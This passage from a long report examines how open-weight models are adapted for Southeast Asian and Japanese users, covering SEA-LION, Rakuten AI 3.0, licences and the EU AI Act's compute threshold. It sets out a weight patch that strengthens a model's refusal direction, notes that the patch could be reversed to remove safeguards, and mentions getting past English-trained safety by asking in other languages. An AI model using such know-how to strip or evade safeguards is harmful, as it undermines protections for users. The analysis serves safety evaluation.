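|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

In two of the four families, the adapted models were on average slightly better than the originals at resisting harmful requests. The most consistent loss was in general ability. The small Qwen models had a different problem. They refused far more harmless requests than the original did, which their users would notice sooner than a loss of safety.

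The averages also depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. They preferred well-documented models and deliberately included some that people had made unsafe. Meta's unaligned pretrained version is counted among the eight altered Llama 3.2 models. Excluding it reduces the average loss in resisting harmful requests from 4.9 points to 3.1, and excluding the next-worst model as well reduces it to about one point.

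The scoring is also unreliable. Three AI judges labelled each answer, and all three agreed on only 22 per cent of them. Some answers that began with a refusal were still labelled successful attacks. The study is therefore better evidence that the effects of adaptation vary widely than of their exact size. Most of this variation was unplanned, and the same may be true of which Japanese versions of Qwen kept its political refusals.

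### A patch for finished models

Han and Takahashi also propose a repair that needs no further training. It relies on earlier evidence that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to a direction in its internal activations. They identify this direction in the original aligned model and strengthen it in the altered one.

1. They give the original about 6,000 harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal state at the end of each.
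2. They subtract the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is the direction *v*. They do this separately for each layer of the model.
3. In the altered model, they replace certain tables of weights, *W*, with *W* + λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*).

The last step multiplies a table's contribution along *v*, the part linked to refusal, by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. For the smallest models, λ is 0.2, which makes that part 20% stronger.

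The patch raised the small Llama models' average score for resisting harmful requests by 8.5 points, to above the original's, but lowered their score for answering harmless requests by 2.1. Someone adapting a larger model would be trading one kind of bad fit for another. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, the patch raised the score for resisting harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless ones by 7.6, and the average of all four scores fell slightly.

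The choice of harmless prompts seems to matter. The patch had made two models more prone to needless refusals, but replacing the harmless prompts with general instructions made them less prone instead. An older method, which adds a much larger correction to the weights, gave the small Llama models the same overall improvement without increasing needless refusals, though the new patch is easier to attach and remove.

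The main limit for a local adapter is that the patch can only strengthen what the original model learned. If Llama was never cautious about medicines in Bengali, the patch may have little caution to strengthen. The researchers also don't report scores by language or test whether a patch made from Qwen brings back political refusals that an adapter has removed. Because someone who wanted a less safe model could reverse the patch, the researchers plan to control its release.

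### What a small adapter would need

None of these studies reports what fine-tuning cost, but several report how much data and computing time they used, and the amounts are small. The harder requirement is usually knowledge that the person adapting the model must have before starting.

| Repair | Data | Computing time | What the adapter must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the worst-served groups (Czolgowski and Iyasele) | 1,180 survey answers | 14 minutes on one processor | How the answers change for everyone else |
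| Weighted preferences (Oh and colleagues) | Choices by more than 20 people in each country | Not given | Which disagreements are worth keeping |
| Targeted safety examples (Bakman and colleagues) | 50 good answers added to 1,000 | Not given | Which subjects the training has damaged |
| Safety patch (Han and Takahashi) | About 6,000 prompts, once for each original model | 1 to 2 minutes on one processor | Which original the model came from |

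Testing a repair can take more computing than making it. Czolgowski and Iyasele needed 6,300 single-number answers to test one model on all 63 groups, which took about 16 minutes. They had to do this before and after training, so the testing took longer than the training. Han and Takahashi scored each model on roughly 5,000 prompts before and after applying the patch, and had three other models judge every answer.

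Labor probably costs more than computing. Someone adapting a model to Bengali would need speakers to write examples, translate tests and check that an AI judge interprets the answers correctly. A modest check is affordable. For example, Yoon, Park and Ritter had one native speaker per language compare only about 100 pairs of answers. Collecting data on what a population thinks is much harder. The World Values Survey's latest wave didn't cover Poland, so researchers testing a Polish model had to use Slovaks' responses as a stand-in.

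Most of this evidence comes from small models. Only da Silva and colleagues and Han and Takahashi went above 13 billion parameters, and neither tested a model close to the size of DeepSeek's R1 or Kimi K3. Larger models might learn finer distinctions between groups. In one of da Silva and colleagues' tests, German training raised the fidelity of a 31-billion-parameter model by 0.37, far more than the average. But repairs may also work less well on larger models, as the weighted preferences did, or have worse side effects, as the safety patch did. The results are most useful to organisations like the start-up in Dhaka, which can probably afford only a small model.

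Because training is cheap, such a start-up has less excuse for releasing a model it hasn't tested, but somebody has to write good Bengali test questions first. If the original developer published such questions with its model, along with the model's answers, anyone who fine-tuned it could see what their training had changed.

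## National and commercial models built on foreign bases

Organisations much larger than the start-up in Dhaka also build on other people's models. AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, has adapted models from the United States, China and Switzerland for Southeast Asia. It names its bases and publishes results in seven languages, but leaves much of the safety work to others. Rakuten has an AI team of 1,000 people and thousands of NVIDIA chips, according to Bloomberg's *Rakuten AI Boss Diverges From Big Tech in Prioritizing Low Cost* (2025), yet its largest Japanese model appears to be based on DeepSeek's V3. Rakuten did not name a base when it announced the model.

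### SEA-LION's changing bases

AI Singapore's SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) models are one of two families of national language models in a S$70 million programme, according to a minister's speech, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025).

AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION, released in December 2023, from scratch rather than building on a foreign model. It used a trillion tokens, 13 per cent of them in Southeast Asian languages, compared with less than 0.5 per cent for Meta's Llama 2. Noor and Kanitroj (2025), in *Speaking in Code*, report that a major reason for starting from scratch was that AI Singapore wanted to use only copyright-free text and couldn't check what another developer had used.

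Few developers in the region could afford to do the same. Noor and Kanitroj count 35 Southeast Asian language models released between 2020 and 2024, and most of their makers fine-tuned a foreign model because that was cheaper and easier. The Vietnamese PhoGPT and the Malay MaLLaM were also trained from scratch, but neither had more than 5 billion parameters.

AI Singapore later switched to foreign bases too. *SEA-LION* (2025) presents versions of Llama and Google's Gemma for 11 languages, including English and Chinese. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on another Southeast Asian model, reports how much text AI Singapore added to the next generation. The table also includes two releases from 2026.

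| SEA-LION version | Base | Main added training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (December 2023) | None | 1 trillion tokens, from scratch |
| 3 (described in April 2025) | Llama and Gemma | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and merging |
| 4, Gemma version (2025) | Gemma 3 | About 500 billion tokens in 11 languages |
| 4, Qwen version (November 2025) | Qwen3-32B | About 100 billion tokens in 7 languages |
| 4.5 (May 2026) | Qwen3.6-27B | Distillation from a larger Qwen model, then merging |
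| 4.8 (September 2026) | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 | 33.5 or 150 billion tokens, then distillation and merging |

The Qwen version attracted the most attention, but the same generation includes versions built on Gemma and on the Swiss model Apertus, as AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection on Hugging Face shows. Within ten months, AI Singapore had also built on Nemotron. TechNode, a technology news site, reported that Singapore had moved SEA-LION from Meta's models to Alibaba's, which makes the change sound more final than it was.

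Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025) gives several reasons for choosing Qwen3-32B. Alibaba had pretrained it on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, including some Southeast Asian text. The model was small enough to run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba also helped with the later stages of training, while AI Singapore supplied the regional data and did the testing.

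Alibaba Cloud has an obvious interest in promoting its own model, but IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives a similar explanation. Its *National Multimodal LLM Programme* says that SEA-LION can inherit the strengths of leading open models while improving their coverage of the region's languages.

A base model can also pass on unwanted traits. Ten months before the Qwen version came out, Noor and Kanitroj warned that Qwen might bring in views filtered to suit the Chinese government. Alibaba Cloud's announcement doesn't address this. The 100 billion added tokens were about 0.3 per cent of the amount Alibaba had used for pretraining, and they covered languages rather than Chinese politics in particular. The refusals may still have disappeared, since a few well-chosen examples can change a model a lot, but somebody would have to test the model to find out.

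At 16 bits each, 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes, so anyone with a 32-gigabyte laptop has to use a quantised copy. AI Singapore released 4-bit and 8-bit copies for this purpose. Refusals returned in an 8-bit copy of Perplexity's R1 1776, which is a good reason to test AI Singapore's copies as well as the original.

### How much the added training helped

The Nemotron version provides the best evidence that SEA-LION serves its users better than its base model does. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how AI Singapore adapted two NVIDIA models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, and reports how each performed before and after.

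AI Singapore tested the models with SEA-HELM, a set of tests it maintains for Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers help plan and write the questions, and the team avoids machine translation where it can. AI Singapore adjusts the scores for guessing, runs each model eight times and averages the results.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | SEA-LION (30B) | Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | SEA-LION (120B) |
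|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Malay | 58.0 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Average | 46.9 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

The larger model improved overall in every language, and about three-fifths of its total gain came from Burmese and Tamil, the two languages that NVIDIA's original handled worst. On questions about local culture, its Burmese score rose from 0 to 37.7 and its Tamil score from 18.8 to 47.5. People who favour local adaptation hope for this outcome, in which the speakers whom the original developer served worst gain the most.

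It also took fairly little compute. The final training runs for the larger model took roughly 8,700 processor-hours, less than a twentieth of what Harvey used to adapt Kimi K3.

The smaller model's results are more mixed. AI Singapore describes improvements in all seven languages, but the model's Thai score was slightly lower than Nemotron 3 Nano's. On questions about Thai culture, the adapted model scored 49.0, while Nano scored 50.7 and NVIDIA's newer 30-billion-parameter model scored 65.6. On general knowledge in Malay, it scored 53.3, compared with 61.6 and 71.2 for the two NVIDIA models. A Malaysian school wanting a small model to answer factual questions might do better with NVIDIA's original.

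AI Singapore compares the new models only with NVIDIA's, so the results don't show whether people who used an earlier SEA-LION should switch. This matters particularly for Tamil speakers because the new models inherit Nemotron's tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. It splits Tamil, Khmer and Lao text into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokeniser did. A model that can read 128,000 tokens at once can therefore fit only about a fifth as much Tamil, and a customer who pays by the token would pay about five times as much for the same text.

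More training data can't fully make up for the limits of NVIDIA's tokeniser, as AI Singapore acknowledges. It kept the tokeniser because changing it would have meant altering parts of the model that NVIDIA had already trained. SEA-HELM doesn't cover Khmer or Lao, so speakers of those languages can't tell from the results whether the training worked.

Another risk is that AI Singapore, which built the model, its training data and the test, could favour the skills it knows it will measure, even without meaning to. The gains in Burmese and Tamil are too large to dismiss on these grounds, but an independent test would make the smaller gains more convincing.

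Evidence of benefits to users is thinner. In *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Thian interviews Mark Pereira, AI Singapore's head of partnerships for AI products. Pereira says migrant workers in Thailand used SEA-LION to understand the law and resolve disputes, and he credits the model with understanding their backgrounds as well as their languages. These workers are a good example of people whom an English-centred model might serve badly, but the article doesn't report how many of them used SEA-LION or whether its legal advice was right.

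### Safety work left to the next user

AI Singapore warns in the model card for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that developers and users should do their own safety fine-tuning. It gives the same warning in the card for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*, a smaller model that can read images.

The warning probably means that AI Singapore did no safety training of its own. Taken literally, it is probably wrong, because AI Singapore built version 4.5 on a Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and version 4.5 has probably inherited some of Alibaba's refusals. A deployer could easily misread the warning and assume either that the model will answer anything or that it is as cautious as Qwen.

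The warning is also hard to reconcile with what Pereira told Thian. Pereira pointed out that most global models get their safety training in English, so people can get around it by asking in another language, and argued that SEA-LION's fluency in the region's languages makes it more resistant to this. That's plausible, since a model has to understand a request to recognise that it is harmful. But according to the model card for version 4.5, AI Singapore didn't test that version against deliberate attempts to get around its safeguards. A model that understands Burmese better could also give more useful answers to dangerous questions in Burmese.

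AI Singapore offers a separate safety model, SEA-Guard, which it trained to spot harmful content from a Southeast Asian point of view. Deployers can run it alongside SEA-LION, much as Meta expects developers to run Llama Guard. SEA-HELM now also includes a safety test, which measures how well models identify culturally inappropriate requests and answers. The test is useful for choosing a filter, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot will refuse harmful requests, because a model might correctly label a request as harmful and then carry it out.

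The training of SEA-LION version 4.8 shows two ways in which an original developer's alignment can get into a derivative, even if the derivative's developer starts from a version that has only been pretrained. One is distillation, which AI Singapore did in an unusual way. It had SEA-LION generate its own answers and used a larger model's corrections to train it, instead of training it to copy the larger model's answers.

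1. SEA-LION (the student) writes an answer to a training prompt.
2. At each token of that answer, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra (the teacher), which has 550 billion parameters, supplies the probabilities it would have given to its own likeliest choices.
3. Training then adjusts the student to reduce the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

The difference at each token is

penalty = Σ *s*(*k*) × ln[*s*(*k*) / *t*(*k*)]

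where *s*(*k*) is the probability that the student gives to token *k*, and *t*(*k*) is the teacher's. Suppose somebody asks a dangerous question in Thai, and the student has a 10 per cent chance of starting its answer with a refusal, while the teacher has a 90 per cent chance. If we treat every other way of starting as a single option, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. It falls to zero only when the student is as likely to refuse as the teacher.

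The teacher model can pass on its refusals only if the training prompts trigger them. AI Singapore describes its prompts as instruction-following examples in about eight languages, so they may have included few dangerous or political questions.

After distillation, AI Singapore merged each SEA-LION model with one of NVIDIA's finished models. This mixed some of NVIDIA's alignment directly into the weights, regardless of the prompts used in distillation. It may well have made SEA-LION safer. But NVIDIA couldn't have tested the result, and AI Singapore would need to ask the merged models harmful and harmless questions in each language to know what had carried over.

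AI Singapore is better placed to do this than most of its users. It already works with native speakers of all seven languages, whereas a legal-aid group in Thailand might have only a few staff who speak Burmese. The warning in the model card is honest and far more helpful than no warning, but it leaves the work to people who are less able to do it. AI Singapore also disclaims liability for any damage the model causes.

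### Rakuten AI 3.0 and its unnamed base

Rakuten presented its largest model as a Japanese achievement. When it announced the model on 18 December 2025, the company credited "the best models from the open source community", along with its own data, engineering and research, but didn't name those models (Rakuten, 2025). An official from Japan's economy ministry welcomed the news in the same announcement. The ministry's GENIAC programme, which supports AI model development in Japan, had paid part of the training cost.

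Rakuten (2026) released the weights on 17 March under the Apache 2.0 licence. In the new announcement, Rakuten called the model Japan's largest high-performance AI model and again did not name a base model.

Within a day, users had found a configuration file in the download that gave the model's type as "deepseek_v3", according to King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site. The number of layers and other settings also matched DeepSeek V3's. DeepSeek had released V3 under the MIT licence, which requires people who pass on copies to keep its copyright notice, but the site reports that Rakuten's download had no such notice. After users complained, Rakuten added a NOTICE file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright.

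King of Computer Media is openly hostile to Rakuten and calls its model a renamed DeepSeek V3, ignoring the further training that Rakuten describes. 磯野 and 熊谷 (2026), researchers at Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, are more cautious. In *日本と ASEAN・グローバルサウスが構築すべき非覇権型 AI協力の枠組み*, they write that press reports had pointed to the possible use of a Chinese open-weight model and that critics objected to the lack of transparency.

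Rakuten very likely built on DeepSeek's weights, because it would have had little reason to acknowledge DeepSeek's copyright if it had copied nothing. The notice could in principle refer to code rather than weights, but comparing the two models' public weights would settle this.

Which version of V3 Rakuten used can't be determined from the configuration file, because DeepSeek published a pretrained version and a chat version with the same design. In December, Rakuten described fine-tuning "foundation models", which it defined as models pretrained on vast amounts of data, for conversation and following instructions. This hints that it used the pretrained version, which would probably have fewer political refusals to pass on. If Rakuten did use that version, saying so would have reassured some of the people worried about Chinese censorship.

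Rakuten's web page about its models identifies Mistral-7B as the base of its 2024 model, but the entry for version 3.0 repeats the line about the open-source community.

### What Rakuten tested

Rakuten's published tests mostly measure ability. In December, it reported a score of 8.88 out of 10 on 80 open-ended questions in Japanese, slightly above GPT-4o's 8.67. In March, it added tests of Japanese culture and history, graduate-level reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. None of the tests it names measures safety, political slant or needless refusals.

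The December comparison also leaves out DeepSeek V3, so it is impossible to tell how much of the model's Japanese score came from Rakuten's training and how much from DeepSeek's. AI Singapore's tables are much more useful for this because they include the original models, even where those did better.

Rakuten may have tested safety without publishing the results. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed eleven months before the release, describes how it classifies AI risks according to Japanese and international standards. In *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について*, Saito and Hirate (2025), two Rakuten managers, told a government panel on AI security that the company filters and monitors its services to stop them from responding to malicious requests. Because of how Rakuten develops its models, they were not very worried that attackers might have planted bad examples in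 its training data. That reasoning covers only the data Rakuten controls, not the data DeepSeek used to train V3.

In the model card, Rakuten warns people who download the model that it may produce biased, inaccurate or unsafe output, and asks them to put suitable safeguards in place. The same warning would fit almost any language model. If Rakuten had warned that the base came from a Chinese developer, a Japanese newspaper, for instance, would have known to ask the model about Taiwan and Tiananmen before using it. This is a reasonable precaution because Ito and Takaguchi found that some Japanese derivatives of Qwen still refused to answer such questions, though they tested none built on DeepSeek.

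Most people affected by Rakuten's choices probably never see the model card. The model had only 81 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, while Rakuten planned to use it across its shopping, finance, travel and entertainment services. Someone who wants help choosing a suitcase is unlikely to see the model refuse a political question. The case is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of harm to users.

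### What counts as a domestic model

Japanese critics were especially annoyed that public money had gone into a model with a Chinese base. Whether this broke the spirit of the programme depends on what "domestic" means. Rakuten says GENIAC selected the company to develop models optimised for Japanese. A company can do that with a foreign base. Ito and Takaguchi also found other derivatives of Chinese models registered as domestic base models.

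*Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, from Japan's Digital Agency, defines domestic foundation models as large language models "developed in Japan". The agency wants them to suit Japanese vocabulary, expressions and cultural values, and hopes they will support Japan's technological independence. The document doesn't specify whether a model adapted in Japan from foreign weights counts as domestic.

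These aims can conflict. Further training in Japan can make a foreign model suit Japanese speakers, but the country would still depend on a foreign developer for the next base model. The origin of the weights should matter a great deal to the Digital Agency if it wants independence, but not much if it mainly wants better answers.

The agency's trial will provide some evidence about the answers. Officials will see replies from different models without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer. The government's AI system is meant to reach 180,000 employees, so this could be a better test of whether models suit their actual users than most public benchmarks. But a blind comparison will expose a problem inherited from a base model only if somebody happens to ask the right question. Such a problem might appear when a diplomat drafts a note about Taiwan, but not in thousands of routine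 letters.

Singapore avoids some of this confusion. Its ministers call SEA-LION a national model, but AI Singapore puts "Qwen" or "Nemotron" in the names of versions built on those models, so users can tell from a name like Qwen-SEA-LION that Singapore didn't train the model from scratch. Japan could keep its broad definition and require public projects to name their base models. This would be compatible with what 磯野 and 熊谷 recommend. They don't want Japan to ban Chinese models, but they want countries to understand the risks and decide for themselves.

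American companies have also publicly named the Chinese models they build on. Perplexity put R1 in its product's name, and Harvey described its use of Kimi K3 in detail. The table compares them with the Asian models.

| Model | Base | Intended public | What the adapter reported testing | What it disclosed about the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION 4.5 | Qwen3.6-27B | Speakers of seven Southeast Asian languages, and English | Language, culture, conversation, detection of toxic text | Named it and warned of no safety alignment |
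| SEA-LION 4.8 | Nemotron 3 | The same | Similar tests, plus recognising unsafe content | Named it and showed its scores |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Very probably DeepSeek V3 | Japanese speakers and companies | Language, culture, reasoning, mathematics | Named no base when it released the model |
| Harvey's Tenet | Kimi K3 | Lawyers | Legal assignments | Named it |
| Perplexity's R1 1776 | DeepSeek R1 | Perplexity's customers and the public | Evasive answers on sensitive subjects | Named it |

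Of the four adapters, only Perplexity set out to change its base model's politics, and it tested what it had changed. The others mostly tested whether their models were better at their intended jobs. As a result, nobody checks for a problem unless an adapter already knows and cares about it.

### Why adapters choose a base

Cost is the most obvious reason to use somebody else's model, and it also affects which model adapters choose. Rakuten reported that in trials its model cut the cost of running its services by up to 90 per cent compared with other companies' leading models. The saving is on processing text, not on developing the model, but it explains why a company with a large, low-margin online business might want weights it can run itself.

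A model's size also limits who can use it. AI Singapore can offer its 32-billion-parameter Qwen version to people with laptops, while Rakuten's 671-billion-parameter model requires a cluster of expensive processors. Pereira told Thian that AI Singapore plans to make smaller models for local devices and models for particular fields, such as healthcare. The smaller models would help people with little money or a poor internet connection, but the Nemotron results suggest that these people could benefit less from local adaptation than users of the larger model.

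Developers who adapt models also look for a base that already handles their language. Qwen's support for 119 languages was a selling point in Southeast Asia, and its share of the region's new models reached a quarter in 2024, according to Noor and Kanitroj. Before 2023, every Southeast Asian model built on an existing base used an American one. But a long list of supported languages doesn't guarantee a good tokeniser or equal quality in each language, as Nemotron's Tamil and Burmese scores show.

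A permissive licence lets adapters sell what they build and publish it under terms of their choice. AI Singapore, for example, released its Qwen versions under the MIT licence. Help from the supplier can also matter. Alibaba gave AI Singapore technical support for the Qwen version, and NVIDIA shares credit for the Nemotron version. A small organisation without such a partner might find the same base much harder to adapt.

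Hardly any of these reasons concern how the original developer aligned the model, so adapters get its refusals as part of the package.

The range of available base models is also changing. TMTPost's *免费的代价* reported in September 2026 that Chinese developers have begun to use open licences to charge foreign customers. In December, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. To decide on a release, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest one already available for download and with leading closed models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek still supports open weights, but foreign developers may get its best future models late or not at all.

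American companies are also releasing more open-weight models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron and, since December 2026, Amazon's Ergo. Companies worried about political refusals in Chinese models therefore have more alternatives, but an American base has its own learned behaviors, and its developer may never have tested it in Burmese or Japanese. AI Singapore has shown that an organization adapting these models can change suppliers within a year. After each change, it has to find out what the new base refuses in every language its users speak.

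## What licences and laws assign to whom

Most open licences disclaim liability for any damage a model causes, as AI Singapore does for SEA-LION. A licence is an agreement between the developer and whoever downloads the model, so it can settle which of them bears a cost. But a patient who uses a clinic's chatbot is not a party to that agreement, and what they can claim depends on the law.

### What the licences require

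MIT and Apache 2.0, the standard permissive licences, let anyone use, change and sell a model for any purpose. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama and attached a use policy with a long list of banned uses.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | None | None, but no right to use the developer's trademarks | Banned uses, and a separate licence for the very largest companies |
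| What an adapter must pass on | The copyright notice and the licence | The licence, existing notices and a note of which files changed | The licence, a notice, the words "Built with Llama" and a model name that begins with "Llama" |
| What the developer promises about the model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who pays if an outsider sues the developer | Not covered | Not covered, unless the adapter offers its own warranty | The adapter, if the claim concerns its use of Llama |

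Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company needs a separate licence if it had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. This requirement affects a handful of Meta's rivals but not companies like the start-up in Dhaka.

Llama's naming rule affects many more people. A company that publishes a model built on Llama must start the model's name with "Llama", which shows customers where it came from. DeepSeek's MIT licence required Rakuten only to keep a copyright notice. Meta probably wanted the advertising, but its rule does more to disclose a model's origin than any term in the permissive licences.

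Meta's use policy bans military work, espionage and practising medicine without a licence, among many other things. It also requires adapters to tell end users about any known dangers of their systems. This requirement is the closest any of the three licences comes to addressing poor fit, but an adapter doesn't have to disclose a danger it doesn't know about. The start-up, for example, could comply without ever testing its chatbot's caution in Bengali.

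On paper, the licences put nearly all the responsibility on adapters and deployers. Meta has since dropped some of its own conditions. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Saini's *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who runs the British open-technology group OpenUK, calling this licence "markedly different from Llama" because it has no commercial restrictions. Apache 2.0 also has no naming rule or list of banned uses.

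### Llama in Chinese military research

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama. In a paper published that June, they described fine-tuning an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama to process intelligence and answer military questions. Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at a state-owned Chinese aircraft maker who had used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare.

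Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could do little about it. The licence allows Meta to end a user's rights and demand that they delete the model. To enforce that, Meta would have had to pursue Chinese army institutes under a contract governed by Californian law, and the institutes already had the weights.

The reports don't show that Llama helped the Chinese army much. The researchers had used only about 100,000 military dialogues, which Meta's head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, dismissed as a tiny amount. Days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, so its ban on military use had exceptions for users it approved of.

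Licence terms restrain companies with a reputation to protect much more than people who adapt models anonymously. Rakuten, for example, added DeepSeek's notice after users complained, but an anonymous developer can upload a derivative under a different licence, and many do. A model's original developer can write a warning about untested languages into the licence, but can't count on anyone passing it on to end users.

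### The European Union's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives most duties concerning a model to its "provider". The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads a model to somebody else's hub is still the provider, so the hub takes on none of these duties by hosting it.

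The Act covers "general-purpose" models. As a rough test, the Commission counts any model that can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

Someone who adapts a model becomes the provider of the altered version only if they significantly change the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". That is hard to judge, so the Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the adaptation took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

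SEA-LION's Qwen version shows how high this threshold is. For many language models, the Commission accepts the estimate

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, and AI Singapore added about 100 billion.

- Alibaba's training: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations
- The one-third threshold: about 2.3 × 10²⁴
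- AI Singapore's added training: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.9 × 10²²

AI Singapore's added training is about 0.3 per cent of the original training. It would have had to train on about 12 trillion more tokens to become a provider. If the start-up in Dhaka fine-tuned the smallest Llama 3.1 on ten million tokens of health leaflets, it would use less than a millionth of the computing Meta used to train the model.

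If developers adapting a model can't reasonably find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², for the rest. SEA-LION's Qwen version would reach 58 per cent of the lower threshold. AI Singapore also trained Google's Gemma 3 on about 500 billion more tokens. For the 27-billion-parameter size, that comes to about 8.1 × 10²² operations, more than twice the lower threshold.

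Google has published its token count for Gemma 3, so the fallback doesn't apply. Oddly, though, the rule makes someone who adapts a model more likely to end up with a provider's duties if the original developer keeps its training figures secret.

The bigger problem for alignment is that computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Ten censored examples changed a small Qwen model's answers about Taiwan, and compression brought back refusals in Perplexity's model, but neither would come anywhere near the one-third threshold.

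The broader test behind the indicator might not cover them either, because a new political slant is not obviously a change in generality or capabilities. Removing the safeguards from a very powerful model could well change its systemic risk, even if it took little computing. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that adapter as a provider. The guidelines don't bind the courts.

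The European Commission had a good reason to set the threshold high, because few of the people who have fine-tuned Qwen, for instance, could handle a provider's paperwork. In its summary of the guidelines, the Commission writes that most fine-tuning will fall outside the rule. It expects more people who adapt models to cross the threshold as they use more computing power.

An adapter that does cross the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the adapter takes on all the duties for such models.

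### What the original developer still owes

Since AI Singapore stays below the threshold, Alibaba remains the provider of the model underneath SEA-LION. A provider normally has to do five things:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
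- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first, second and fifth of these duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B under Apache 2.0, and its training took less than 10²⁵ operations, so only the copyright policy and the training summary seem to remain. The model came out before August 2025, so Alibaba has until August 2027 to produce them.

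Neither document has to cover what the model refuses or which languages it was tested in. The exemption also removes the requirement to write the document meant for adapters, on the theory that a model with public weights is already transparent. But Perplexity could not tell from R1's weights what the model would refuse.

One useful condition of the exemption is that the developer has to publish information about how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. A conscientious developer would list untested languages among the limitations, but the Commission doesn't ask for this.

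Whether a model qualifies also depends on its licence. The Commission rules out licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users, which excludes Llama's. It also rules out separate commercial licences for particular uses, so Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 probably fail too. It accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Meta could therefore owe adapters more documentation for a Llama model than for Muse Glimmer, which has a more permissive licence.

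### What falls on whoever builds a system

The AI Act treats a model and a product built with it separately. A company that turns SEA-LION into a recruitment tool is the provider of an AI *system*, and its duties depend mainly on what the system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the main "high-risk" uses, including sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring borrowers and controlling safety in robot-assisted surgery.

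The law comes closest to requiring a good fit in its rules for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test such a system to suitably represent the people it is meant for and to reflect the place and setting where it will be used. For example, the company selling the recruitment tool, not Alibaba, would have to consider whether its tests covered Thai applicants if employers were going to use the tool on them.

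Most chatbots aren't high-risk, and the main duty that applies to them is to tell people they are talking to a machine. The clinic's chatbot could be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs outside approval, but probably not if it only gave general information.

Under the Act, people who run a model for private purposes also have no duties as deployers, which fits Hartford's argument that a model on someone's own computer is their own business. Article 2 excludes systems used only for military purposes, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act would therefore not have covered ChatBIT even if a European army had built it.

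### Keeping a model out of Europe

A developer can also avoid becoming a provider by excluding its model from the EU market. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The Commission normally treats the American developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the Canadian company becomes the provider.

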